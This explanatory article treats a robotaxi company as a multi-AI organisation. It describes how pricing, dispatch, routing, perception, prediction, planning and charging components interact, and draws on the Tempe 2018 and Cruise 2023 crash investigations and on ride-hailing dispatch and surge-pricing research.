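# Multi-AI organisations: how the AI components of a firm such as a robotaxi company interact and serve one purpose

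## The AI components of a robotaxi company and the course of one ride

A robotaxi company carries paying passengers in cars driven by software. Other software sets the fare, picks a car for each rider, chooses the roads and sends empty cars towards the next likely customers, and people in an office help when a car meets something its software cannot resolve. Each of these is a component, meaning a part of the company's operation with its own task, inputs and outputs. A component is usually an AI system and sometimes a team of people. Components meet at interfaces, which cover both what one component passes to another and what each assumes about it. When the routing software passes on an arrival time of six minutes, the software that assigns cars treats that time as correct.

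A company's governing purpose is what it exists to achieve, including the limits it accepts on how. For a robotaxi company, that is roughly to move people around a city at a profit without injuring anyone or breaking traffic law. No single component has all of this as its task. The pricing software works with revenue and the driving software tracks every pedestrian in range, but neither has the other's data. This raises the questions of what makes components with such different tasks serve one purpose, and who is responsible when a failure that begins in one component causes harm through another.

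A multi-AI organisation is one whose work depends on several AI components with separate tasks and on the people who work among them. The term is not established, but it overlaps with some older ones. In software engineering, a compound AI system is a product that combines several models and tools, such as a chatbot that sends a question to a search engine and passes the results to a language model. The software inside a robotaxi is a compound AI system, but the term leaves out the company around the car. In computer science, a multi-agent system consists of several agents that each observe and act for themselves in a shared environment. The agents need not share an owner or an aim, so rival bidders in an auction form a multi-agent system. In engineering, a system of systems joins separately managed systems that could each run alone, such as the airports, airlines and control centres of air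 traffic. Most components of a robotaxi company could not run alone. Dispatch software, for example, has no use without cars. The service comes closer to a system of systems when an outside company, called a fleet partner, runs part of it, such as dispatch, charging or cleaning.

### The industry in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market with about 4,000 vehicles. It plans to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The company does not publish exact fleet sizes. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's September estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver. The estimates also list Austin and Atlanta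 as cities where riders book Waymo's cars through Uber.

Published counts of Waymo's markets differ. When the company opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (Holt, 2026) counted 14 cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas, and the same blogger's *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver* (2026) gave 15 on the same day. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) had already reported 15 in mid-August, before those three cities opened. Staged openings probably explain part of the difference. In Dallas, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the service began in February for people on an interest list, admitted nearly 150,000 of them, and opened to everyone only in August, so counts made in between could include or exclude the city. The newest figure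 is 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*), but the evidence supports only "about 15".

Tesla's fleet is younger and has grown abruptly. In early June the Texas vehicle register listed 42 Tesla robotaxis, of which about 20 were in service without a human supervisor, according to 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*. By mid-November it listed 1,507, against 1,321 for Waymo, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The number of cars carrying riders can be much lower than the number registered, as the June figures show. Many of the new cars are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. Texas had 1,107 of them by 29 November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). Kothari, in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, lists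 eight cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla serves riders, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where its cars still have supervising drivers.

Zoox, owned by Amazon, is smaller. It announced paid rides in Las Vegas in August, days after the US road-safety regulator allowed commercial use of its cars, which have no controls for a human driver (Reuters, *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*, 2026). It began serving its first airport, also in Las Vegas, in September (Fox Business, *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*, 2026).

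The Chinese search company Baidu runs a robotaxi service named Apollo Go. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports that the service had a footprint of 30 cities as of October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter. The 30 cities include places such as London, where the cars are still being tested. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the same quarter.

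### One ride, from request to drop-off

Suppose a rider in San Francisco opens the app at six on a weekday evening and types in a destination across town. The pricing component receives the pickup and destination addresses, the estimated trip time, the number of free cars nearby and a demand forecast, and returns a fare. This has to happen in about a second, because the rider is waiting and may have a competitor's app open.

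After the rider accepts, the request goes to dispatch, which assigns cars to riders. Dispatch receives the position, battery charge and estimated arrival time of every available car. It can compare many possible pairings in a few seconds before sending one car the assignment. It may pass over the nearest car if that car lacks the charge for the trip or is the only one within reach of another rider.

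Routing then turns the pickup point and destination into a sequence of roads. It uses a map, current traffic and the operating limits, which are the roads, weather and other conditions in which the company or its regulator allows the cars to drive themselves. These limits can change suddenly. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). After such a ban, routing has to send a cross-town trip along ordinary streets. The trip may take longer, and the new estimate affects the fare and when dispatch can expect the car back.

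The automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives the car without a human driver, then takes over. Engineers usually divide its work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of what is around the car, such as a cyclist twelve metres ahead moving at a certain speed. Companies use different sensors. 刘's article cites an investment bank's comparison in which Waymo relies on detailed maps and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, while Tesla relies on cameras and less detailed maps. Prediction uses the description to forecast how each road user will move over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning uses the forecasts and the route to choose the car's path and speed, which a control program converts into steering, throttle and braking. Some developers replace the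 separate modules with a single neural network.

The cycle repeats many times a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so slow perception uses up braking distance even when it is correct. Nothing outside the car can take part in a decision at that speed. Dispatch, routing and the people in the office can change where the car is going, but the onboard computer controls whether it brakes for a child in the road.

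Halfway across town, a road crew has closed the lane and a worker is waving traffic through on the wrong side of the road. The car stops and sends its camera images to remote assistance, where people answer a car's questions or suggest a path but do not steer it. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel nearly 140 metres if a person took ten seconds to reply, so the driving system must keep the car safe by itself until an answer arrives. It must also check the suggested path against what its own sensors detect. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, a newsletter analysis of figures from California's passenger-transport regulator, counted 161,824 such stops in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. Zhou Guang, who heads the Chinese self-driving developer DeepRoute, told 刘 that a fleet operator has to separate problems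 that need a response within seconds from those that can wait for minutes. A blocked lane with a passenger on board is probably urgent, while a dirty seat can wait.

Near the destination, planning looks for a legal place to stop. The rider gets out, the app takes payment, and the car reports to dispatch that it is free.

### After the rider leaves

Repositioning moves empty cars to where the company expects riders, using demand forecasts for the next several minutes to an hour or so. The charging component plans further ahead. It uses battery levels, electricity prices and the number of free chargers to assign each car a time and place to plug in, with the aim of having few cars charging during the evening rush. Chargers are scarce, so giving one car a place prevents another from using it. Economists call the value to the whole company of one more unit of a scarce shared resource its shadow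 price. In this case, the resource might be a free charger at half past five. A good charging schedule depends on this value, although it does not appear on any invoice.

Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the quarter before. Across 4.08 million rides, that averages about 3.9 empty miles for each ride, and the average ride was 4.25 miles. Some of the empty miles are unavoidable trips to pickup points, but miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half in one quarter.

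Wang Haojun, the finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, gave 刘 the usual argument for growth, which is that with more cars on the road, dispatch works more efficiently and cars drive empty less. Californian figures fit this argument at first. An earlier analysis that Hubbard cites found that the share of miles driven with a passenger rose from 45% to around 58% as the service matured. The share then fell to about 52% in a quarter when total mileage grew by 18% and rides fell by 3%. Hubbard's possible explanations include a fleet growing ahead of demand, preparation for new territory, and an earlier freeway pause that ended only in late July, but Hubbard says the data are not enough to choose between them. Wang's argument must at least be limited to cases where ridership keeps pace with the fleet.

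Changing the software takes longer than any of these decisions. When a fault affects safety, a company in the United States may have to file a recall, a formal safety correction, with the road-safety regulator. The cars often don't have to be brought in, because the company corrects the fault with a software update.

The table lists the components in the order they were used during the ride. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates, and companies draw the boundaries between components differently.

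| Component | Main inputs | Output | Time to decide | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Trip estimate, free cars, demand forecast | Fare | About a second | Revenue; share of riders who accept |
| Dispatch | Requests, car positions, battery charge, arrival times | A car for each rider | Seconds | Waiting time; completed rides |
| Routing | Map, traffic, operating limits | Sequence of roads | Seconds | Travel time; accuracy of arrival estimates |
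| Perception | Sensor data | Objects with position and speed | Milliseconds | Missed and false detections |
| Prediction | Objects, map | Likely paths of other road users | Milliseconds | Distance between forecast and actual paths |
| Planning | Forecasts, route, traffic rules | The car's path and speed | Milliseconds | Collisions per million miles; comfort |
| Remote assistance | Camera images, the car's question | Answer or suggested path | Seconds to minutes | Response time; correct answers |
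| Repositioning | Demand forecast, empty cars | Destinations for empty cars | Minutes | Empty miles; later waiting times |
| Charging | Battery levels, free chargers, electricity prices | Charging schedule | Minutes to hours | Cars available at busy times; energy cost |

The measures in the last column partly depend on one another. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291. The regulator counts even slight contact as a collision. Hubbard calculates a rate of 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such figures. But the number of miles depends heavily on repositioning. If that component sends more empty cars down quiet streets, collisions per mile can fall without any improvement in the driving. Hubbard therefore also divided collisions by rides, and that rate fell too, by roughly 29%. This suggests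 that empty driving does not explain all of the improvement, which a manager could not have known from the per-mile figure alone.

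## How errors pass from perception to driving inside the car

Perception usually passes on a list of objects. Each entry gives the object's position, speed, direction and size, and a class label such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. Most entries also have a track, which links successive detections of the same object. A two-second track shows, for example, that a cyclist is drifting left, which a single detection of the cyclist's position would not.

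Prediction forecasts each object's path from its track and label. The track records the object's recent motion, and the label gives a rough idea of what it will do next, since cars tend to follow their lane and people on foot may cross it. Planning then checks whether any forecast path crosses the car's own. In a strictly modular system, planning has no access to the camera images, so it cannot brake for a person whom perception has missed or put in the wrong place.

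A single class label leaves out a lot. Suppose perception calculates a 40% chance that a distant shape is a vehicle, 35% that it is a bicycle and 25% that it is a pedestrian. Suppose also that a vehicle in that position has a 1% chance of crossing into the car's lane, a bicycle 30% and a pedestrian 80%. The overall chance that the object will cross is then

0.40 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.80 ≈ 0.31.

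If perception passes on only the most likely label, "vehicle", prediction uses the 1% risk figure instead of 31%. A planner that slows down for any risk above 5% would then keep its speed when it would otherwise have slowed, even though the sensors had collected the same data.

The single label is also unstable. If the next measurement lowers the chance of a vehicle to 37% and raises that of a bicycle to 38%, the overall risk barely changes. But the label changes to "bicycle", and the risk that prediction uses jumps from 1% to 30%. Developers can make these changes less frequent by waiting for several consistent detections, but at 45 mph a car covers 20 metres every second it waits. If perception passes on all the probabilities instead, the system still has to filter them at some stage, because city streets are full of objects with a small chance of doing something dangerous. A car that braked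 for all of them would be unpleasant to ride in and more likely to be hit from behind.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the software's design and its recorded output.

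Uber's software labelled objects as vehicles, bicyclists, pedestrians or "other", which meant unknown. The label determined what goal, if any, the prediction component assigned to an object. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, although the software could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the prediction component stopped using its earlier positions. These rules produced the following sequence.

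| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
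| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors worked, and radar detected the woman when the car was still more than 100 metres away. She was walking across the road from left to right, and a few successive positions would have shown this whatever label the software gave her. But each time the software changed her label, it dropped her earlier positions from the calculation. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software applied the goal for that label and predicted that she would travel up the next lane with the traffic. The slowing shown in the table occurred because the car was approaching a right turn on its route, not in response to her.

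At 1.5 seconds planning chose a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software was programmed to hold off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path. No warning sounded when the delay began. NTSB investigators learned that Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. Uber was using planning to compensate for unreliable perception, but the delay also held back braking for real hazards.

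After the one-second delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking harder would have softened the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Even without the delay, the limits left little time to brake. The software registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and braking that builds up at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared.

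Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car would have avoided her, because slowing down would have given her time to walk clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed, but the lack of a priority rule still looks like a serious omission.

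The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. She had been looking down for five of the last six seconds. But the design relied on her as the main protection in an emergency and gave her almost no warning when one occurred.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the delay and let the car brake hard to soften a collision it could not avoid. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking in time to miss her. Because the software labelled her correctly at that distance, the simulation was a weak test of how it would handle an object whose label kept changing.

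### San Francisco, October 2023

A crash on 2 October 2023 led California to suspend the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

An empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light at about 9:29 p.m. while a pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where the robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the first impact.

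Perception labelled and tracked the pedestrian correctly for about 35 seconds, until the Nissan struck her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, prediction had also produced paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But planning compared each path only with the robotaxi's own, and no component checked whether she and the Nissan would collide, so the possible collision had no effect on the robotaxi's speed.

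After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's perception system tracked her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before contact, when the car was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from the point of impact and travelling at 18.4 mph. Perception last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact. The car braked in response to a cruder signal, which indicated only that something occupied the space ahead. The braking command came 0.25 seconds before contact and reduced the speed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

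Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been just early enough to prevent the impact, since the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed while she was still walking through its lane. The prediction component had correctly forecast that she would be out of the way in time, but the extra speed left less room for anything unexpected.

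The robotaxi's next action depended on another component, the collision detector. It registered an impact and used the latest object tracks to work out which part of the car had been hit. Just before contact, the pedestrian was hidden from the lidar sensors that supplied those tracks, except for one raised leg bent outwards towards the next lane. The track put her beside the car, so the detector classified a frontal impact as a side impact.

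A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software rated a side impact as less severe and responded by trying to pull the car over in the outermost lane. The car had already stopped in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. After less than a tenth of a second at rest, the car moved off with the pedestrian underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

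Throughout this, one of the car's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs. Perception detected them briefly but never labelled or tracked them. The car stopped because her body resisted its movement, which made a wheel slip 3.8 seconds after the first contact. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference between the wheels' rotations triggered a stop, and the car came to rest three seconds later. Koopman, drawing on the Quinn Emanuel report, notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

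Exponent identified the side-impact error as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. In its summary, Cruise called the map error "not a leading cause". The distinction seems weak, because the car would probably have stayed where it was if either input had been correct.

The changing labels, which mattered greatly in Tempe, were harmless at this stage because Cruise's collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle, including any it could not identify, as a vulnerable person. This was a sensible precaution against uncertain labels, but Cruise had no comparable one for uncertain positions. The collision detector relied on perception to locate the impact, so it repeated perception's mistake. The check that worked used the wheel sensors, which did not depend on perception.

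Neither investigation found a broken sensor, and Exponent found no software faults, meaning that the programs had run as written. Testing each module against its own specification would probably have missed most of these errors, because the specifications helped cause them.

### Separate modules or one network

In both crashes, engineers had decided in advance which facts about an object would reach prediction and planning. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a typical early design, in which the record for a vehicle might have had fields for its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, and any information without a field was not passed on.

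A neural network can instead learn what to pass on. One part of the network sends another a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and training determines what the numbers represent. For a pedestrian, they might encode the position of the head, arms and legs. In end-to-end training, software measures how far the network's chosen driving actions differ from good ones and adjusts every part of the network to reduce the error, working back from the path to the sensors. If discarding an object's past movement leads to bad paths, training makes the network more likely to keep it.

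Tesla has moved furthest in this direction among the companies with large American fleets. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that Tesla once preferred separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found human values hard to write as code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his argument that a network can learn subtle value judgments from real driving. *Introduction: A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* quotes him calling the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". Uber's system is a good example, because it discarded an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, which nothing about driving requires.

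How much a network gains from this depends on its training examples. People pushing bicycles across a road at night are uncommon, and people trapped under a car are far rarer, so ordinary driving provides few examples of either. Simulation can supply more if someone thinks of the case. Koopman cites Cruise staff who used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software could have tracked the pedestrian through the collision.

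Waymo trains its system end to end but keeps it in distinct parts. The Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov explains in Understanding AI that this is possible because "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, not how the network is structured. *PARA-Drive* (2024) had already described a research trend towards such mixed designs, and noted that it was still unclear which arrangement was best.

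According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of its model quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A third, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate the car's path. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the sensor part producing a list of objects as well as embeddings. Waymo keeps the object list partly because it makes the system's output easier to check.

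The Gemini-based part adds its own interface. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, and this part can signal that the car should turn around or take another road. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control, so their signals are useful only if they still apply when they reach the faster parts of the system.

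Waymo also has a separate validation layer on board, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. How much protection this adds depends on the layer's inputs. If it uses the same object list as the rest of the system, the check will also miss any pedestrian absent from that list, much as Cruise's collision detector relied on a wrong track. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its 2025 account lists signals for validating paths among the outputs of the world decoder, which also generates the paths. This suggests the separation is incomplete, though the layer may have other data.

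Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He gave no test results, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo favours would also protect its head start. Waymo's rivals have commercial motives too, and Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and the British developer Wayve play down the separate parts in their systems because investors like the simpler story. Wayve's own diagram, for instance, includes a "safety expert sub-system". The published evidence that either design is safer is weak.

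A single network's disadvantage for investigators is clearer. The NTSB could tabulate labels and predicted paths because Uber's software calculated them as separate steps, but a single network may have no such steps to record. IoT Insider reports that Wayve's competitors raise this objection. Investigators could still replay the sensor data with the bicycle removed and see whether the path changed. This would show whether the bicycle affected the path, but not whether the network had mistaken it for a vehicle or misjudged its speed.

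Developers can also train a network to list objects alongside the path, as Waymo did with a research model called EMMA. But the list is a second output and may not reflect what determined the path, so a network could list a pedestrian correctly and still choose a path that hits her. Engineers at Motional, another self-driving developer, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed a method for making such networks easier to interpret.

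A single network would also leave several interfaces in place. In Tempe, it could have replaced the labels and the discarded history, but the one-second delay and the disabled Volvo brakes were separate decisions about what happened after the software detected a hazard. In San Francisco, the lane map, the collision detector and the rule for pulling over would have remained unless Cruise had also trained the network to handle the aftermath of a collision. According to Exponent, Cruise's prediction module was already an end-to-end neural network, but this did not help when the planning software did not account for the conflict between two of its forecasts. Separate dispatch and routing software also sets the car's destination and route, and training a driving network does not adjust that software.

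## How pricing, dispatch, repositioning and charging affect one another

Pricing, dispatch, repositioning and charging all depend on the same cars. A car on its way to a distant rider cannot pick up a nearer rider who asks a minute later, and a car at a charger cannot pick up anyone. A fare that is too low can therefore lead to long waits, and long drives to riders can drain batteries.

### Dispatch as a matching problem

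The simplest dispatch rule is to send the nearest free car. Suppose that two cars are free and two riders, X and Y, are waiting, with these pickup times in minutes:

| | Rider X | Rider Y |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Car 2 | 4 | 10 |

If dispatch serves the nearest pair first, car 1 drives two minutes to X and car 2 drives ten minutes to Y, for a total of 12 minutes. If it matches both riders together, car 1 drives three minutes to Y and car 2 drives four minutes to X, for a total of 7 minutes. Rider X waits two minutes longer, but rider Y waits seven minutes less, and the cars spend five fewer minutes driving empty.

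When a firm has hundreds of cars, its dispatch software gives every possible pair of car and rider a weight, which measures how good the pairing is. It then picks the set of pairs with the highest total weight, using each car and each rider at most once. Mathematicians have had exact methods for this since the 1950s, so the difficult part is choosing the weights. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains that the American ride-hailing company Lyft collects requests for a few seconds and then matches them all at once. Collecting for longer gives the software more pairs to choose from, but riders wait longer to learn whether a car is coming.

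Pickup times say nothing about where a trip will leave the car. A ride to the airport is worth more when the airport is short of cars, because the car will soon find another rider there. Lyft therefore estimates a value V for each place and time, which is the money an average free driver there will earn over the following hours. The software then scores a trip as

r + (1 − p)(γ^d × V(end) − V(start)),

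where r is the expected fare, p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later earnings count for less.

Suppose a free car is in a district where V is $50. If we ignore cancellations and the discount, a $20 trip to a suburb where V is $30 scores 20 + 30 − 50 = 0, and a $15 trip to the centre, where V is $60, scores 15 + 60 − 50 = 25. The $15 trip is better for the fleet, although a dispatcher that compared only fares would choose the $20 trip.

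Lyft's software learns these values by reinforcement learning, adjusting its estimates using the results of its own decisions. After each match, it moves V(start) a little towards the fare plus V(end). When a driver stays idle, it slightly lowers the value of the driver's location. The estimates for Miami rose on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and fell again within days.

If the marketing department discounts fares in one neighbourhood for a week, dispatch software that learns from fares will start to treat the neighbourhood as a poor place to leave a car. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi dealt with this by replacing each fare with a rolling average for the area before the software learned from it. The average filters out short promotions, but it presumably also delays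 the software's response to permanent fare changes.

### What the field tests measured

A company cannot test a dispatch method by giving it to half of the riders. Both halves share the same drivers, so if the new method spreads the drivers out better, riders on the old method benefit too and the measured difference shrinks. Lyft and DiDi instead switched whole cities back and forth between the old method and the new one.

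In Lyft's 2021 tests, the share of requests for which the company found no driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and it adopted the method everywhere. The 13% is a relative fall, so if 5 in every 100 requests had previously gone without a driver, the new method would have found drivers for fewer than one of those 5.

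DiDi tested its method for two weeks in five cities. Drivers' total income rose by an average of 1.34%, weighted by the number of requests. It rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in the two largest markets. Of the two smallest, income fell by 0.74% in one and rose by 0.15% in the other, where a smaller share of requests was completed. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that where cars and riders are sparse, sending the nearest car is already close to the best choice. After DiDi made the method its main way of dispatching in one international market, they estimated a 5.3% improvement in a major performance measure by comparing that market with others. This comparison is weaker evidence than switching the method on and off, since other things may have changed in that market at the same time.

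*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes from the DiDi test that the reliably measured gains are around 1%, because the existing matching software was already good. That seems a fair reading, but DiDi switched every three hours. Lyft found that most of its measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, because the software can move drivers only by giving them trips. If DiDi's cities took as long to settle, much of its data came from the transition, and the test probably understated the effect.

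### How a low fare can reduce the number of trips

Better matching cannot help much when hardly any cars are free, and the number of free cars depends largely on the fare. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) describes how a ride-hailing service that sets its price too low sends cars on long drives to distant riders, and so completes fewer trips.

Their model counts cars. Of L cars in service, O are idle and the rest are either driving to a pickup or carrying a rider. Let Y be the number of trips completed per hour, t the average trip time and T(O) the average pickup time, both in hours. At any moment tY cars are carrying riders and T(O)Y are on their way to one, so

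L = O + tY + T(O)Y, which gives Y = (L − O)/(t + T(O)).

The pickup time falls as O rises because the nearest idle car is usually closer when more cars are idle. If cars could drive in straight lines at a constant speed, four times as many idle cars would halve the pickup time.

Having fewer idle cars affects Y in two opposite ways. It puts more cars to work, which raises the numerator, but it also lengthens every pickup, which raises the denominator. The table shows both effects for an invented fleet of 100 cars, with 15-minute trips and a pickup time of 30 minutes divided by the square root of O.

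| Idle cars | Pickup time (minutes) | Cars driving to a pickup | Cars carrying a rider | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | 16 | 48 | 192 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 28 | 56 | 224 |
| 4 | 15 | 48 | 48 | 192 |
| 1 | 30 | 66 | 33 | 132 |

The fleet completes 192 trips an hour whether 36 cars are idle or 4. With 4 idle, riders wait three times as long and half of the working cars are empty.

A low fare moves the fleet down the table, toward longer pickup times. Suppose the fare is so low that 260 people an hour would ride if a car came within seven or eight minutes. The fleet can complete at most about 224 trips an hour. If dispatch immediately sends a car to every request, the idle cars soon run out, each new rider gets a car from farther away, and the number of completed trips starts to fall. This continues until the wait has put off enough people. If 192 riders an hour are still willing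 to wait 15 minutes, the fleet settles at 192 trips an hour. At a higher fare, the company could have served as many riders with five-minute pickups and earned more from each.

Human drivers make this worse. They earn less when they spend their time on long pickups, so some go home and L shrinks as well.

Castillo and colleagues looked for the effect in Uber's Manhattan data from December 2016 to February 2017. As a warning sign, they used the number of idle cars divided by the number driving to a pickup. According to the model, the trouble starts when this ratio drops below some value between a quarter and a half. It was below a half in 11.4% of the half-hour periods they examined and below a quarter in 1.4%. As the ratio approached a half, cancellations and pickup times rose steeply. Slow traffic could account for part of this, since it both lengthens pickups and uses up idle cars. But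 among periods with similar numbers of drivers, the number of completed trips also fell at the longest pickup times, as the formula predicts.

The three economists then fitted the model to Manhattan and varied the price. A price 30% below the best one reduced the total benefit to riders, drivers and the company by 41%, while a price 30% above it reduced the benefit by less than 4%. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how riders and drivers respond to money, and one of the economists worked at Uber, which had an interest in defending surge pricing (raising fares when demand is high). The finding that low prices do more harm than high ones is more convincing than the figures, because it follows from the shape of the formula. A company that is unsure of the right fare should err on the high side. If the company had to charge one fare all week, the best fare in the fitted model would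 be near the top of the range that surge pricing would use, so surge pricing mostly allows lower fares at quiet times.

Dispatch can also prevent long pickups without changing the fare, by refusing requests when no car is close or by queueing riders until one is. *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, the 2025 version of the work, confirms that some changes to matching can avoid the problem. Riders dislike being refused because it makes the app unreliable, and they dislike queueing because they have no car to watch on the map. Either pricing or dispatch has to respond to the shortage of idle cars. If pricing lowers fares so that more riders accept, and dispatch sends a car to all of them, each can do its own task well while the fleet completes fewer trips.

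The formula also shows why small fleets have long waits. With 10 cars in the same area instead of 100, the invented fleet could complete at most about 13 trips an hour, with pickups of around 20 minutes. That is 1.3 trips per car, compared with 2.2 in the larger fleet. Tesla's service may have had this problem in its first year. Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) reported long waits in June, when Tesla had 59 robotaxis across three Texas cities. Long waits are likely with so few cars, although software faults or cars out of service could also cause them. Tesla's Texas fleet has since grown more than twentyfold, so the June reports are a poor guide to its current waits.

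### What changes when the company owns the cars

Human drivers for a ride-hailing company make many small decisions themselves, such as when to refuel, where to wait, and whether a trip is worth accepting. A robotaxi company has to make these decisions centrally for every car.

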